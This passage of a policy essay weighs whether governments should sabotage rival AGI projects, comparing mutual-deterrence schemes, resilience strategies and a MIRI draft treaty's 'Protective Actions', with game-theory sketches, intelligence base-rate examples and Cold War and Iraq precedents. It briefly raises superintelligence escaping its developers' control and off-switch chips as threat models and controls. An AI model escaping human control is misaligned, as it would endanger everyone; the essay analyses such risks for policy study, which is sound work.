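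Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would back down. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of all three.

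The figures are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them matter. Raising all three by ten percentage points would give a result of about 39%, and lowering them by ten would give 15%. They also imply, though Delaney doesn't say so, about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is where a wider war seems most likely. On these numbers, an effective attack is more likely than not to make the United States back down, but not by a wide margin.

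### What governments could do instead

Mueller distinguishes three broad ways a government can prevent attacks on AGI projects: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish them, and reassuring its rival so that it has less reason to attack. He thinks the threat of punishment is a weak defence against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The critics' alternatives to sabotage combine the three in different ways.

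Mazarr calls his own proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Washington would make this official doctrine and publish enough about its forces and plans to make the promise believable. The two countries would also work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons.
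- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and watch for accidents and misuse anywhere.
- **Investment.** It would keep developing and using AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.
- **Resilience.** It would protect AI sites and other infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, and prepare the public to cope with disruption. Mazarr considers this the centre of the strategy.

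A government that adopted this policy would refuse a request to sabotage a Chinese training run, however advanced the run was. But China couldn't easily check a promise not to carry out secret operations. The plan's intelligence gathering makes this problem worse, because spies who get into a laboratory's network to watch its progress often have the access they would need to damage it. If Chinese engineers found American intruders, they couldn't be sure whether the intruders had come to spy or to do damage.

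In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on promises. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They propose making the American AI ecosystem harder to cripple, so that a rival would gain less by striking first, and developing defences against new military uses of AI. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

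A government could begin most of this work without China's agreement, so Rideout is easier to start than a pact. It would also be useful even if nobody attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience may be a competitive advantage.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens those projects, and hides its progress so that a rival wouldn't know where or when to strike. They call this risky, but say it keeps a decisive American victory possible and isn't obviously more dangerous than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would discourage sabotage by others without reassuring them. China could reasonably see it as a plan to win the race while protected from attack,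 and advocates of sabotage say such a plan would justify an attack.

### Whether to harden data centres

All these alternatives involve making AI projects harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an opaque and heavily hardened race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. The defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney thought a state could threaten to sabotage a rival's project merely for building a large underground data centre. The defender also called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and thought it plausible but destabilising.

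Cold War history offers support to both sides. Submarines and buried silos protected the weapons each superpower would use to retaliate, which removed the temptation to strike first. Mazarr wants resilience to do the same for AI. But a country whose missile defences made it feel safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. A hardened data centre may look the same whether its owner wants only to survive an attack, as with the submarines, or is using it to build something that would leave others helpless, which is closer to missile defence.

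Delaney shows that the disagreement affects even ordinary planning. People who prefer MAIM to an American race might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They might also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, meant to keep out the most capable states, so that rivals could see what was happening without needing to resort to bombs. People who prefer the race would harden sites early and spread training across several of them.

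Deliberately weak security would make it harder to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is also a goal of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. Defences good enough to stop criminals but not a major state might keep terrorists out while still allowing sabotage. But they would leave a company's most valuable work open to theft by its strongest competitor, and few companies or governments would willingly accept that.

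Hiding a site is more provocative than strengthening it. Mazarr lists concealment among his forms of resilience, but concealment conflicts with the reassurance he wants to offer. A government can openly install spare transformers, backup cooling and stronger locks, and let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as proof of hostile intent when the builder also refuses transparency and negotiation, so they would have less reason to object to protection that a rival could inspect.

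The construction period would still be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its last chance to sabotage a project might act before the builders finished. It would therefore be safer to agree on inspections before work began than to offer them once the site was secure.

### Whether restraint would last

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. The first version of the model is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country can gain by cheating, so both choose sabotage if the game is played only once.

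*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives scores for the outcomes of a similar choice, whether to race, and the same scores illustrate the problem with sabotage. Two countries get 3 points each if neither attacks and 2 each if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each country therefore does better by attacking, whether its rival holds back (4 points instead of 3) or attacks (2 instead of 0). As a result, both attack and get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

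The result changes if sabotage might start a war. If a country loses 2 points for attacking, to represent that risk, then attacking a restrained rival brings only 2 points, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Two countries that trusted each other to hold back would then have no reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a comparable argument about racing. They think that racing endangers even the likely winner and that a country's own choices affect whether its rival races. They favour cooperation but accept that carefully designed deterrence might help.

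Repeating the game can also sustain restraint. Under the original scores, a country that attacks gets 4 points once and then 2 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. Restraint brings 3 points in every round, so attacking gives a higher expected total only if the chance of another round is below one half.

Covert sabotage weakens this protection because the victim may never discover that anyone cheated. The protection weakens further when a government believes its rival is about to win for good, since it then expects no more rounds and has nothing to lose by breaking trust. Restraint would therefore be easiest to maintain while superintelligence seemed distant, and most likely to fail in the emergency for which Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage available.

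The alternatives are also weak against an AI system that escapes its developers' control. A country that could survive a rival's new weapons might not survive a superintelligence that nobody controls. Delaney therefore thinks the choice between MAIM and an American race depends partly on how likely developers are to make such a system safe without a long pause. Someone who considered that nearly impossible might accept some attacks and some risk of escalation to force a slowdown, while someone who feared a nuclear winter more would put avoiding war first. A promise of restraint can satisfy both only if it comes with another way to stop a project that endangers everyone.

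## The case for sabotage only to enforce an agreement

If states agreed on limits to AI development and on penalties for breaking them, they could promise restraint and still have a way to stop a dangerous project. On this view, sabotage is defensible only against a project that breaks an agreed rule, and only after questions, inspections and warnings have failed. Mazarr's promise of restraint includes no such penalty. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage comes first, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to push states into negotiating limits. Here states agree on the limits first, so no government can set a limit alone and then punish a rival for breaking it.

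No such agreement exists. An official who held this view would therefore have to refuse every request to sabotage a foreign AI project today.

### Threats of sabotage compared with an agreed halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. One, Threat of Sabotage, closely resembles MAIM. Barnett and Scher prefer another, Off Switch and Halt, in which states build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere, then use them to stop frontier development, perhaps for decades.

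Barnett and Scher's main doubt about Threat of Sabotage is whether it would be stable. As long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, states may be able to detect and disrupt a forbidden project in time. If a project needed only a little extra training on an existing model, outsiders might get no warning. Barnett and Scher also suspect that sabotage would get harder with use, because each attack would expose a weakness that the victim could then fix.

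They add that deterrence between states could succeed and still leave the world exposed to AI that nobody controls. The United States and China might convince each other that neither sought domination, then rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. This is a good objection to deterrence that punishes only bids for power. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to act against projects that might escape control. Governments that took this danger too lightly to sabotage such a project probably wouldn't agree to a halt either.

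Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and low under an agreed halt. The ratings are their own judgements, and for the low one they seem to assume that the great powers are already cooperating, so it is of little use for judging the risk of war when one of them cheats.

Mutual threats could also gradually come to look much like an enforced agreement. States that relied on threats might allow more monitoring to prevent false alarms, or dismantle data centres so that a rival would need longer to break out. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships.

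### What the draft agreement permits

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the halt. He proposed open force, and his short article did not include inspections to check the intelligence behind a strike.

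MIRI researchers have since worked out much of the procedure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead and all countries could join. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presented it as an example of a possible agreement.

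The draft bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new models of a size that companies already sell. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to sit in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned level, which makes small hidden clusters a poor way to cheat.

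Article XII covers what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. A member may take them against any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, under these conditions:

- There is credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to.
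- The action is necessary and proportionate, and it keeps harm to civilians as low as the mission allows.
- Except in emergencies, other measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The acting state doesn't use the action to seize territory or change a government, and it stops once the threat has gone.

Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. They don't define "credible evidence", but they make intent easier to prove. Their draft presumes that anyone who carries out unauthorised development beyond the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser needs to show only that the development is happening. The presumption doesn't cover a hidden stock of chips, which breaks a separate article, so the accuser would still need some sign of what the chips were for.

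An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. The Council can recommend a Protective Action, but a member doesn't need its permission to take one, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

### A suspected training site

Suppose both countries have joined, and American analysts notice new power lines and cooling equipment at a Chinese site with no declared chips. They suspect the site holds 10,000 H100s partway through a training run. The table follows the draft's procedure, and its last column is inferred from the voting rules.

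| Step | Time limit | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States sends China a query | China acknowledges it within 36 hours and answers within 5 days | Nobody, though the answer may be useless |
| The Council votes on an inspection | None | Either country |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after the Council calls for it | China, by refusing entry or rejecting inspectors |
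| The Council rules on whether China broke the agreement | None | Either country |
| Members impose sanctions or appeal to the Security Council | None | Each government decides on its own sanctions |
| The United States takes a Protective Action | None | Nobody |
| The United States explains the action in public | At the start, or "as soon as security permits" | The United States can delay it |
| The Council reviews the action | None | Either country |

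If China used all the time allowed, inspectors would enter about six days after the query, plus however long the Council took to agree. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the banned level in a little over two days.

Exceeding the limit on training computation wouldn't mean that China had built superintelligence, because companies have already trained models above it without catastrophe. The low limit gives inspectors a margin for delay, but better training methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

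Covert sabotage would be tempting even before the query, because the query would warn China that someone had noticed the site. If American spies already had access to the site's network, Chinese engineers might then search for them and shut them out. Sabotage would be more tempting if China vetoed the inspection, or if analysts feared that staff would send a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere before inspectors arrived.

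But sabotage at this stage would defeat the purpose of the procedure. The building might contain no AI chips, in which case the United States would have broken the agreement to punish an offence that never happened. If the suspicion was right, the sabotage might destroy evidence that could have persuaded other members to impose sanctions. An official who accepted this position would have to refuse to approve the operation until the query and the request for inspection had failed.

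The draft's exception for emergencies is too loose because it lets the acting state decide for itself whether a situation is too urgent for sanctions or diplomacy. A frightened government could use it to justify sabotaging almost any suspicious site.

### When a great power is the suspect

Because China could veto an inspection of its own site but not American sabotage of it, the draft makes an attack easier to start than an inspection, when a last resort should be harder to start. The review is also weak because the United States could block a finding that its own action was unjustified.

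*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of a 15-state council order an inspection. The council includes the five permanent members of the Security Council. China couldn't block that vote alone, but it might be less willing to join. Another remedy would be to keep the two-country Council but bar each member from voting on inspections of its own territory. The draft's limit of 20 inspections per country each year would give some protection against harassment.

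Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Their best defence is that the agreement would still improve on unregulated threats. Both countries would know the numerical limits in advance and receive all the information the agreement's technical body collected. An American official could look for a definite breach instead of having to judge whether research had become "fully" automated. These advantages are real, but if China blocked an inspection, the two countries would again be threatening each other based on their own intelligence.

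Controls built into the hardware could reduce the need for sabotage. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's data centres. Another option is to make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Switches would not help with undeclared sites, but licensed chips would stop working even there once their licences lapsed, unless someone had found a way around the lock.

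### States outside the agreement

The draft allows action against countries that never joined, which is hard to reconcile with a position based on agreed rules. Only members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, so the response of a nuclear-armed outsider could be as dangerous as anything that critics fear from MAIM.

Defenders can answer that the outsider's neighbours haven't consented to the risk of extinction either. That is a serious moral argument if the project could kill everyone. But it rests on self-defence, much like the argument for MAIM, and would apply just as well without an agreement. Against an outsider, the agreement mainly adds a published limit and several governments' judgement that it is reasonable.

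In practice, few outsiders could build superintelligence if the main chip-producing countries refused to supply them. MIRI notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three companies dominate the market for the memory those chips need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders new hardware while their old chips wore out. It could also give outsiders a reason to join by offering members access to its computing clusters for safe uses.

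This is a better plan than relying on sabotage, because it works slowly and openly and leaves fewer projects to attack. It may still fail against a determined state. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI also concedes that if members weren't sure they could stop an outsider's project, those with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race.

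The draft treats former members the same as other outsiders. The version on the book's website requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time. A country that had signed those terms could hardly complain that it wasn't warned. But a government leaving to race for superintelligence probably wouldn't give up its chips first, so these terms may matter most as an early warning to the remaining members.

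### Whether enforcement can be covert

Enforcement deters other violators only if they learn about it, and they won't if everyone mistakes the attack for a cooling failure. Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit for this reason, although they note that similar agreements often leave it unstated.

Their rule on public statements would let an operation begin in secret, but the state behind it would eventually have to explain why it acted, name the activities and equipment it targeted, and say what would make it stop. They cite Stuxnet as a precedent, but it would have failed this test. The United States and Israel reportedly built the cyberweapon together, and it destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

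A state that stayed silent about its sabotage would also lose much of what the agreement offers it. Other members have promised not to retaliate, but they couldn't apply that promise to an action nobody had admitted to, and the target wouldn't know how to get the attacks to stop.

The draft makes covert sabotage easier in one respect. It lets members monitor one another by cyber means, within international law, and forbids them to interfere with this monitoring. A member that found foreign spies in a data centre's network might have to leave them there, even though they could use the same access to do damage. A safer agreement would separate monitoring from access that allows sabotage, for example by giving inspectors equipment that can read a system's records but can't change them.

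The best argument for lasting secrecy is that deterrence won't work on everyone. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them, so states must make it impossible for them to succeed. Against such an actor, a hidden attack that works is as good as a public one, and it may be easier to repeat.

Yet the other members need to know that somebody has stopped the project. If they believe it is still running, they have as much reason to abandon the agreement and race as they would if nobody had acted. The acting state could reassure them privately without revealing its methods to the target. The draft doesn't require this, and it sets no deadline for the public statement, so a government could claim for years that security didn't yet permit one.

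A fixed deadline for disclosure would settle most of the conflict between secrecy and enforcement. The state that carried out the sabotage might have to inform the Council within days and the public within a few months, but could keep technical details secret. A government unwilling to approve an operation on those terms couldn't use the agreement to justify it.

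## What evidence a government should require first

Before approving sabotage, whether to stop any bid for dominance or only a breach of agreed limits, an official has to know what the rival is building. Some of this is easy to learn. Large data centres are hard to hide. Outside estimates of their power are rough, but a government can usually tell a very large site from a small one. Sales and customs records help analysts count the chips.

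These facts show the size of a project but not what its model can do. Somebody has to test the model to learn that, and a company may keep its best one private. The facts also don't show the project's purpose, since the same chips can train a chatbot, answer customers' questions or help design weapons. Judging how near a project is to a breakthrough is even harder, and its own engineers may not know. Physicists in the 1960s knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needed, so an analyst who knew the size of a reactor could estimate the earliest date for a test. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so an analyst can't make a similar estimate from the number of chips.

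### What an outsider would see of an intelligence recursion

MAIM's proponents draw their red line at an intelligence recursion, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. The table lists some signs a foreign government might look for, inferred from how AI companies work because nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

| Possible sign | How a recursion could cause it | Ordinary explanation |
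| --- | --- | --- |
| A site runs near full power day and night | AI researchers don't sleep | A long training run |
| The company stops releasing models | It keeps the best ones for research | A failed model, or a delay for safety tests |
| Its scientists stop publishing | AI systems have taken over their work | Commercial secrecy |
| Its new models improve unusually fast | Each generation speeds up the next | More chips, or one good idea |
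| Stolen records show AI systems running experiments | AI systems do the research | People still choose the goals and check the results |

Several of these signs would be more convincing than one, but only if they had separate causes. If a company decided to become more secretive, it might stop publishing and hold back its models in the same month, and an analyst could easily count that one decision as two warnings.

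The best evidence would come from inside the company, from an employee or from records of who designed the experiments. Spies would have some time to find a recursion if it took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Inspecting the data centres would reveal more than their proposal to verify where chips are, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Without an inspector or an inside source, a foreign government might not recognise a recursion until the company's models had already improved sharply, leaving little time to act.

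### How often a warning would be right

If dangerous projects are rare, most of the warnings from even a fairly accurate system can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of large AI projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 80% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and the agency flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless projects. Only 16 of its 114 warnings, or about 14%, are right.

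If the agency cut its false alarm rate to 1%, it would flag about 10 harmless projects, and about 62% of its warnings would be right. Better detection would help much less. If it caught all 20 dangerous projects but still flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 17% of its warnings would be right.

A second warning from an independent source with the same error rates as the first would raise the chance that the project was dangerous from 14% to about 57%. But if both warnings came from the same intercepted message, the second would leave that chance at 14%.

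Nobody has measured these rates for AI projects, and the 2% share of dangerous projects matters as much as the other rates. If 20% of projects were dangerous, the first warning would be right about 67% of the time. An official who already believes that a rival is racing for dominance will therefore find the same report much more convincing than a sceptic will. The official may have good reasons for that belief, but those reasons need as much scrutiny as the report.

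### Weighing sabotage against the alternatives

A government can set out the basic test as a formula:

*probability of danger × probability that sabotage works × harm > expected costs of escalation and imitation*

The left side is the harm the government can expect the operation to avert. Imitation means other states copying the operation. Passing this test shows only that sabotage is better than doing nothing, so the government must also compare sabotage with its other options.

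Suppose, again for illustration, that the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Sabotage has a 30% chance of preventing it and would itself do an expected 10 units of harm. Asking for an inspection would do 1 unit of harm and has a 25% chance of preventing the catastrophe, or 5% if the rival refuses to admit inspectors. The table shows the expected harm prevented minus the harm done by each option.

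| Response | Danger 14% likely | Danger 62% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | −5.8 | +8.6 |
| Inspection, and the rival cooperates | +2.5 | +14.5 |
| Inspection, and the rival refuses | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the alternative is doing nothing, the choice here turns on the probability of danger, and sabotage breaks even at about 33%. If the rival accepts an inspection, stronger evidence of danger doesn't make sabotage the better choice. Even if the danger were certain, sabotage would score 20 and the inspection 24. That comparison depends on how much more likely sabotage is to work than the inspection. It can also reverse if the rival refuses, so a government learns something important by asking for an inspection before it attacks.

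An official can use the formula to justify sabotage on almost any suspicion by assuming a bad enough catastrophe. Setting the harm at 1,000 instead of 100 gives sabotage a score of +32 even when the danger is only 14% likely. The remedy is to take the war that sabotage might start just as seriously. With a 14% chance of danger and a 30% chance that sabotage works, the operation has a 4.2% chance of preventing disaster. If a nuclear war would be equally bad, the operation must add less than 4.2 percentage points to the chance of one.

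Another mistake is to treat a crossed red line as proof of danger. Suppose a government is 62% sure that a recursion has begun, and thinks half of all recursions would end in catastrophe. The probability of danger is then 31%, just below the level at which sabotage would break even.

### The American debate over China's bomb

Between 1961 and 1964 the United States considered disabling China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. In June 1961 President Kennedy raised the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

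That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. These included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists who ruled Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on nuclear sites, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open force unrealistic. He warned that China might sign under pressure and then break its promise, and that the United States should expect retaliation if it acted alone.

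Officials also discussed ways to hide the American role. Kennedy talked of sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the sites, according to the head of his arms control agency. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) draws on the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which records White House talk of such an "accident" in June 1963. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without Chinese forces shooting them down. He didn't want a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, and asked for better intelligence. The CIA apparently kept studying the idea of dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams until at least early 1964.

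Above all, Kennedy wanted Soviet help. The Joint Chiefs thought Moscow's cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 without success. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it and said that a bomb would make China more restrained.

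In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963), the State Department's intelligence chief, judged that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb, which gave American officials some reason for hope. But the Soviets weren't willing to join an attack on another communist country to prevent one. While Harriman was in Moscow, China's official news agency accused the United States of courting the Soviets to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, the N.Z. Press Association reported. China was therefore very unlikely to mistake a raid by unmarked aircraft for an accident.

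The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could devastate China, while China couldn't yet reach the United States, so its leaders would probably remain cautious. He expected them to use the bomb mainly to put political pressure on their neighbours, and Washington could counter that pressure by reassuring its allies.

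In April 1964 Johnson finished a study of four kinds of attack: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and sabotage by teams dropped from Taiwan. American bombing would need too many flights, Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and there were no suitable agents in China. A team of 100 men could badly damage a site but not destroy it. Johnson accepted that success would remove an immediate reason for India to build its own bomb. But American intelligence might have missed important sites, and an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and other countries would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack.

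Johnson thought covert sabotage was the most politically feasible option if the United States could dissociate itself from it, but he preferred to hold it in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbour. His superior sent the study to Bundy. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Rostow (1964) described the study as the broad consensus of the State Department, Pentagon, CIA and other officials who had discussed it.

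On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack it alone and unprovoked. They would consider striking the nuclear sites only if fighting broke out, and they would approach Moscow again. Johnson approved this the same day. The Vietnam War and the coming election gave him further reasons to avoid a confrontation. Ten days later, Dobrynin told Bundy that the Soviet government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

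Better intelligence would have made little difference by then. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk didn't need to know exactly when the test would happen, because he knew of no political action he would take in response. A government asking its spies for more evidence should know what finding would change its decision.

### The wrong building

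American analysts knew that China had a nuclear programme, but they misunderstood how it worked. From 1960 they assumed that its first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had. In 1963 spy planes photographed a complex at Baotou that looked like a French plutonium plant, so the analysts decided that it contained a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium, but the plant produced it in January 1964.

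The mistake shaped later estimates too. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that China could have a test site ready within two months. The CIA still expected no test that year, because it thought China lacked the plutonium. China exploded its bomb on October 16, and the debris showed that the bomb contained uranium.

Some of the evidence had supported the correct conclusion. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was active in 1963, but officials in Washington seem to have ignored this. An agent also reported that the Chinese premier had told Mali's president to expect a test in October.

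If Taiwanese commandos had destroyed Baotou in early 1964, they probably would not have stopped the first test. The raid might have slowed later bombs, because Baotou made a uranium compound used in enrichment. The government could have been right about China's aim and still sent men to the wrong place. A government could make a similar mistake with an AI project, such as attacking a company's largest data centre while its most important research ran in a smaller one.

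Later events supported President Johnson's political judgement. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it didn't begin a wave of attacks on its neighbours. Most governments reacted calmly, although Taiwan demanded strikes on the nuclear sites. Leaders in India and Japan considered building their own bombs, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974, so the fear that China's bomb would encourage others had some basis. Johnson appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, which called for an international treaty rather than an attack. Richard Nixon later opened relations with China.

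Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but the Chinese case is weaker evidence for restraint over AI. Washington could deter China from using a few bombs, while those who would sabotage a superintelligence project fear that nobody could deter its owner, or that nobody would control the superintelligence. The intelligence error is more relevant to AI, because analysts made it even though they understood the physics and had photographs of the right plant.

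### Two false alarms

In Iraq, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and reported a threat that didn't exist. In October 2002 they judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying.

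Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so many analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding something. An analyst could make the same mistake with a secretive AI company. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq four months before the invasion and found no active nuclear programme. Giving them more time would have been a good alternative to war.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, suggests how AI could produce a convincing false alarm. It reports that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the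 intelligence report more closely. They found that an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo and the chatbot had identified it wrongly. The analyst had then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Some later accounts changed the story. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, blamed an automated military surveillance platform, but in CNN's account a person questioned the chatbot and circulated the result. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) rightly stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. The near-boarding is therefore plausible but not established, and one source's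 claim that it "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

If the account is accurate, the report's standard format was part of the problem. The chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts, but the finished report looked like any other. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* cites experts quoted by CNN who say American agencies have no single standard for checking AI tools' output. There was still time to recall the aircraft after the error was found, but a computer attack may not leave that time, so officials would have to check the evidence before approving one.

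### Conditions for approval

Some philosophers ask whether uses of force short of war need different rules from war itself. After *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer proposed a separate theory for such force, which he expected to be more permissive than the theory of war. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed the idea in 2013 and added the condition that the force must be unlikely to escalate into war. Helen Frowe has replied that the ordinary rules already cover small uses of force, because a smaller harm needs less to justify it.

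Covert sabotage tests this argument because its immediate damage may be small while the risk of escalation is large. A government that judged it only by the equipment it would break could approve it far too easily. The evidence so far suggests six conditions:

1. The project threatens a catastrophe, and not only a loss of markets or military advantage.
2. Independent sources support that judgement, and analysts who tried to disprove it have failed.
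3. The government has tried inspections, diplomacy and other milder measures, or can explain why they would fail or come too late.
4. The operation is likely to delay the project long enough to prevent the harm.
5. The operation spares lives and essential civilian services, and its effects won't spread beyond the target.
6. Officials have decided what they will say and do if the victim discovers who was responsible.

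The most disputed question is what kind of catastrophe would justify sabotage. Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A company racing to build superintelligence might meet the last two conditions without meaning to injure anyone, since the danger may be that it loses control of what it builds. Advocates of sabotage would then have to argue that recklessness, like hostility, can justify force. That is reasonable if the whole world is at risk, but it would also let states act against many other dangerous technologies.

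People also disagree about how much confidence is enough. Those who fear extinction don't want to wait for the certainty a criminal court would require, but describing a worse catastrophe shouldn't be enough to lower the standard. In the invented example above, the break-even point was about 33%, and it would rise if sabotage became less likely to work or more likely to start a war. An approving official should have to see the estimated probability, the assumptions behind it and any dissenting views, because the phrase "high confidence" alone can conceal as much as it did over Iraq.

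The last-resort requirement is contested because milder measures take time and may warn the target. International law has its own test of imminence, but a government that believed it had met that test would still need a reason for not asking the rival questions first. Fear that the rival might move its model elsewhere would be a better reason than a general belief that the rival can't be trusted.

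Philosophers also disagree about whether force needs a good chance of success to be justified. Many think a victim facing annihilation may resist even without hope. That exception applies poorly to sabotage, because a hopeless operation could start a war that also kills people in uninvolved countries.

Limits on harm are less controversial in principle, but they may rule out the most effective targets, such as a power station that supplies a hospital as well as a data centre.

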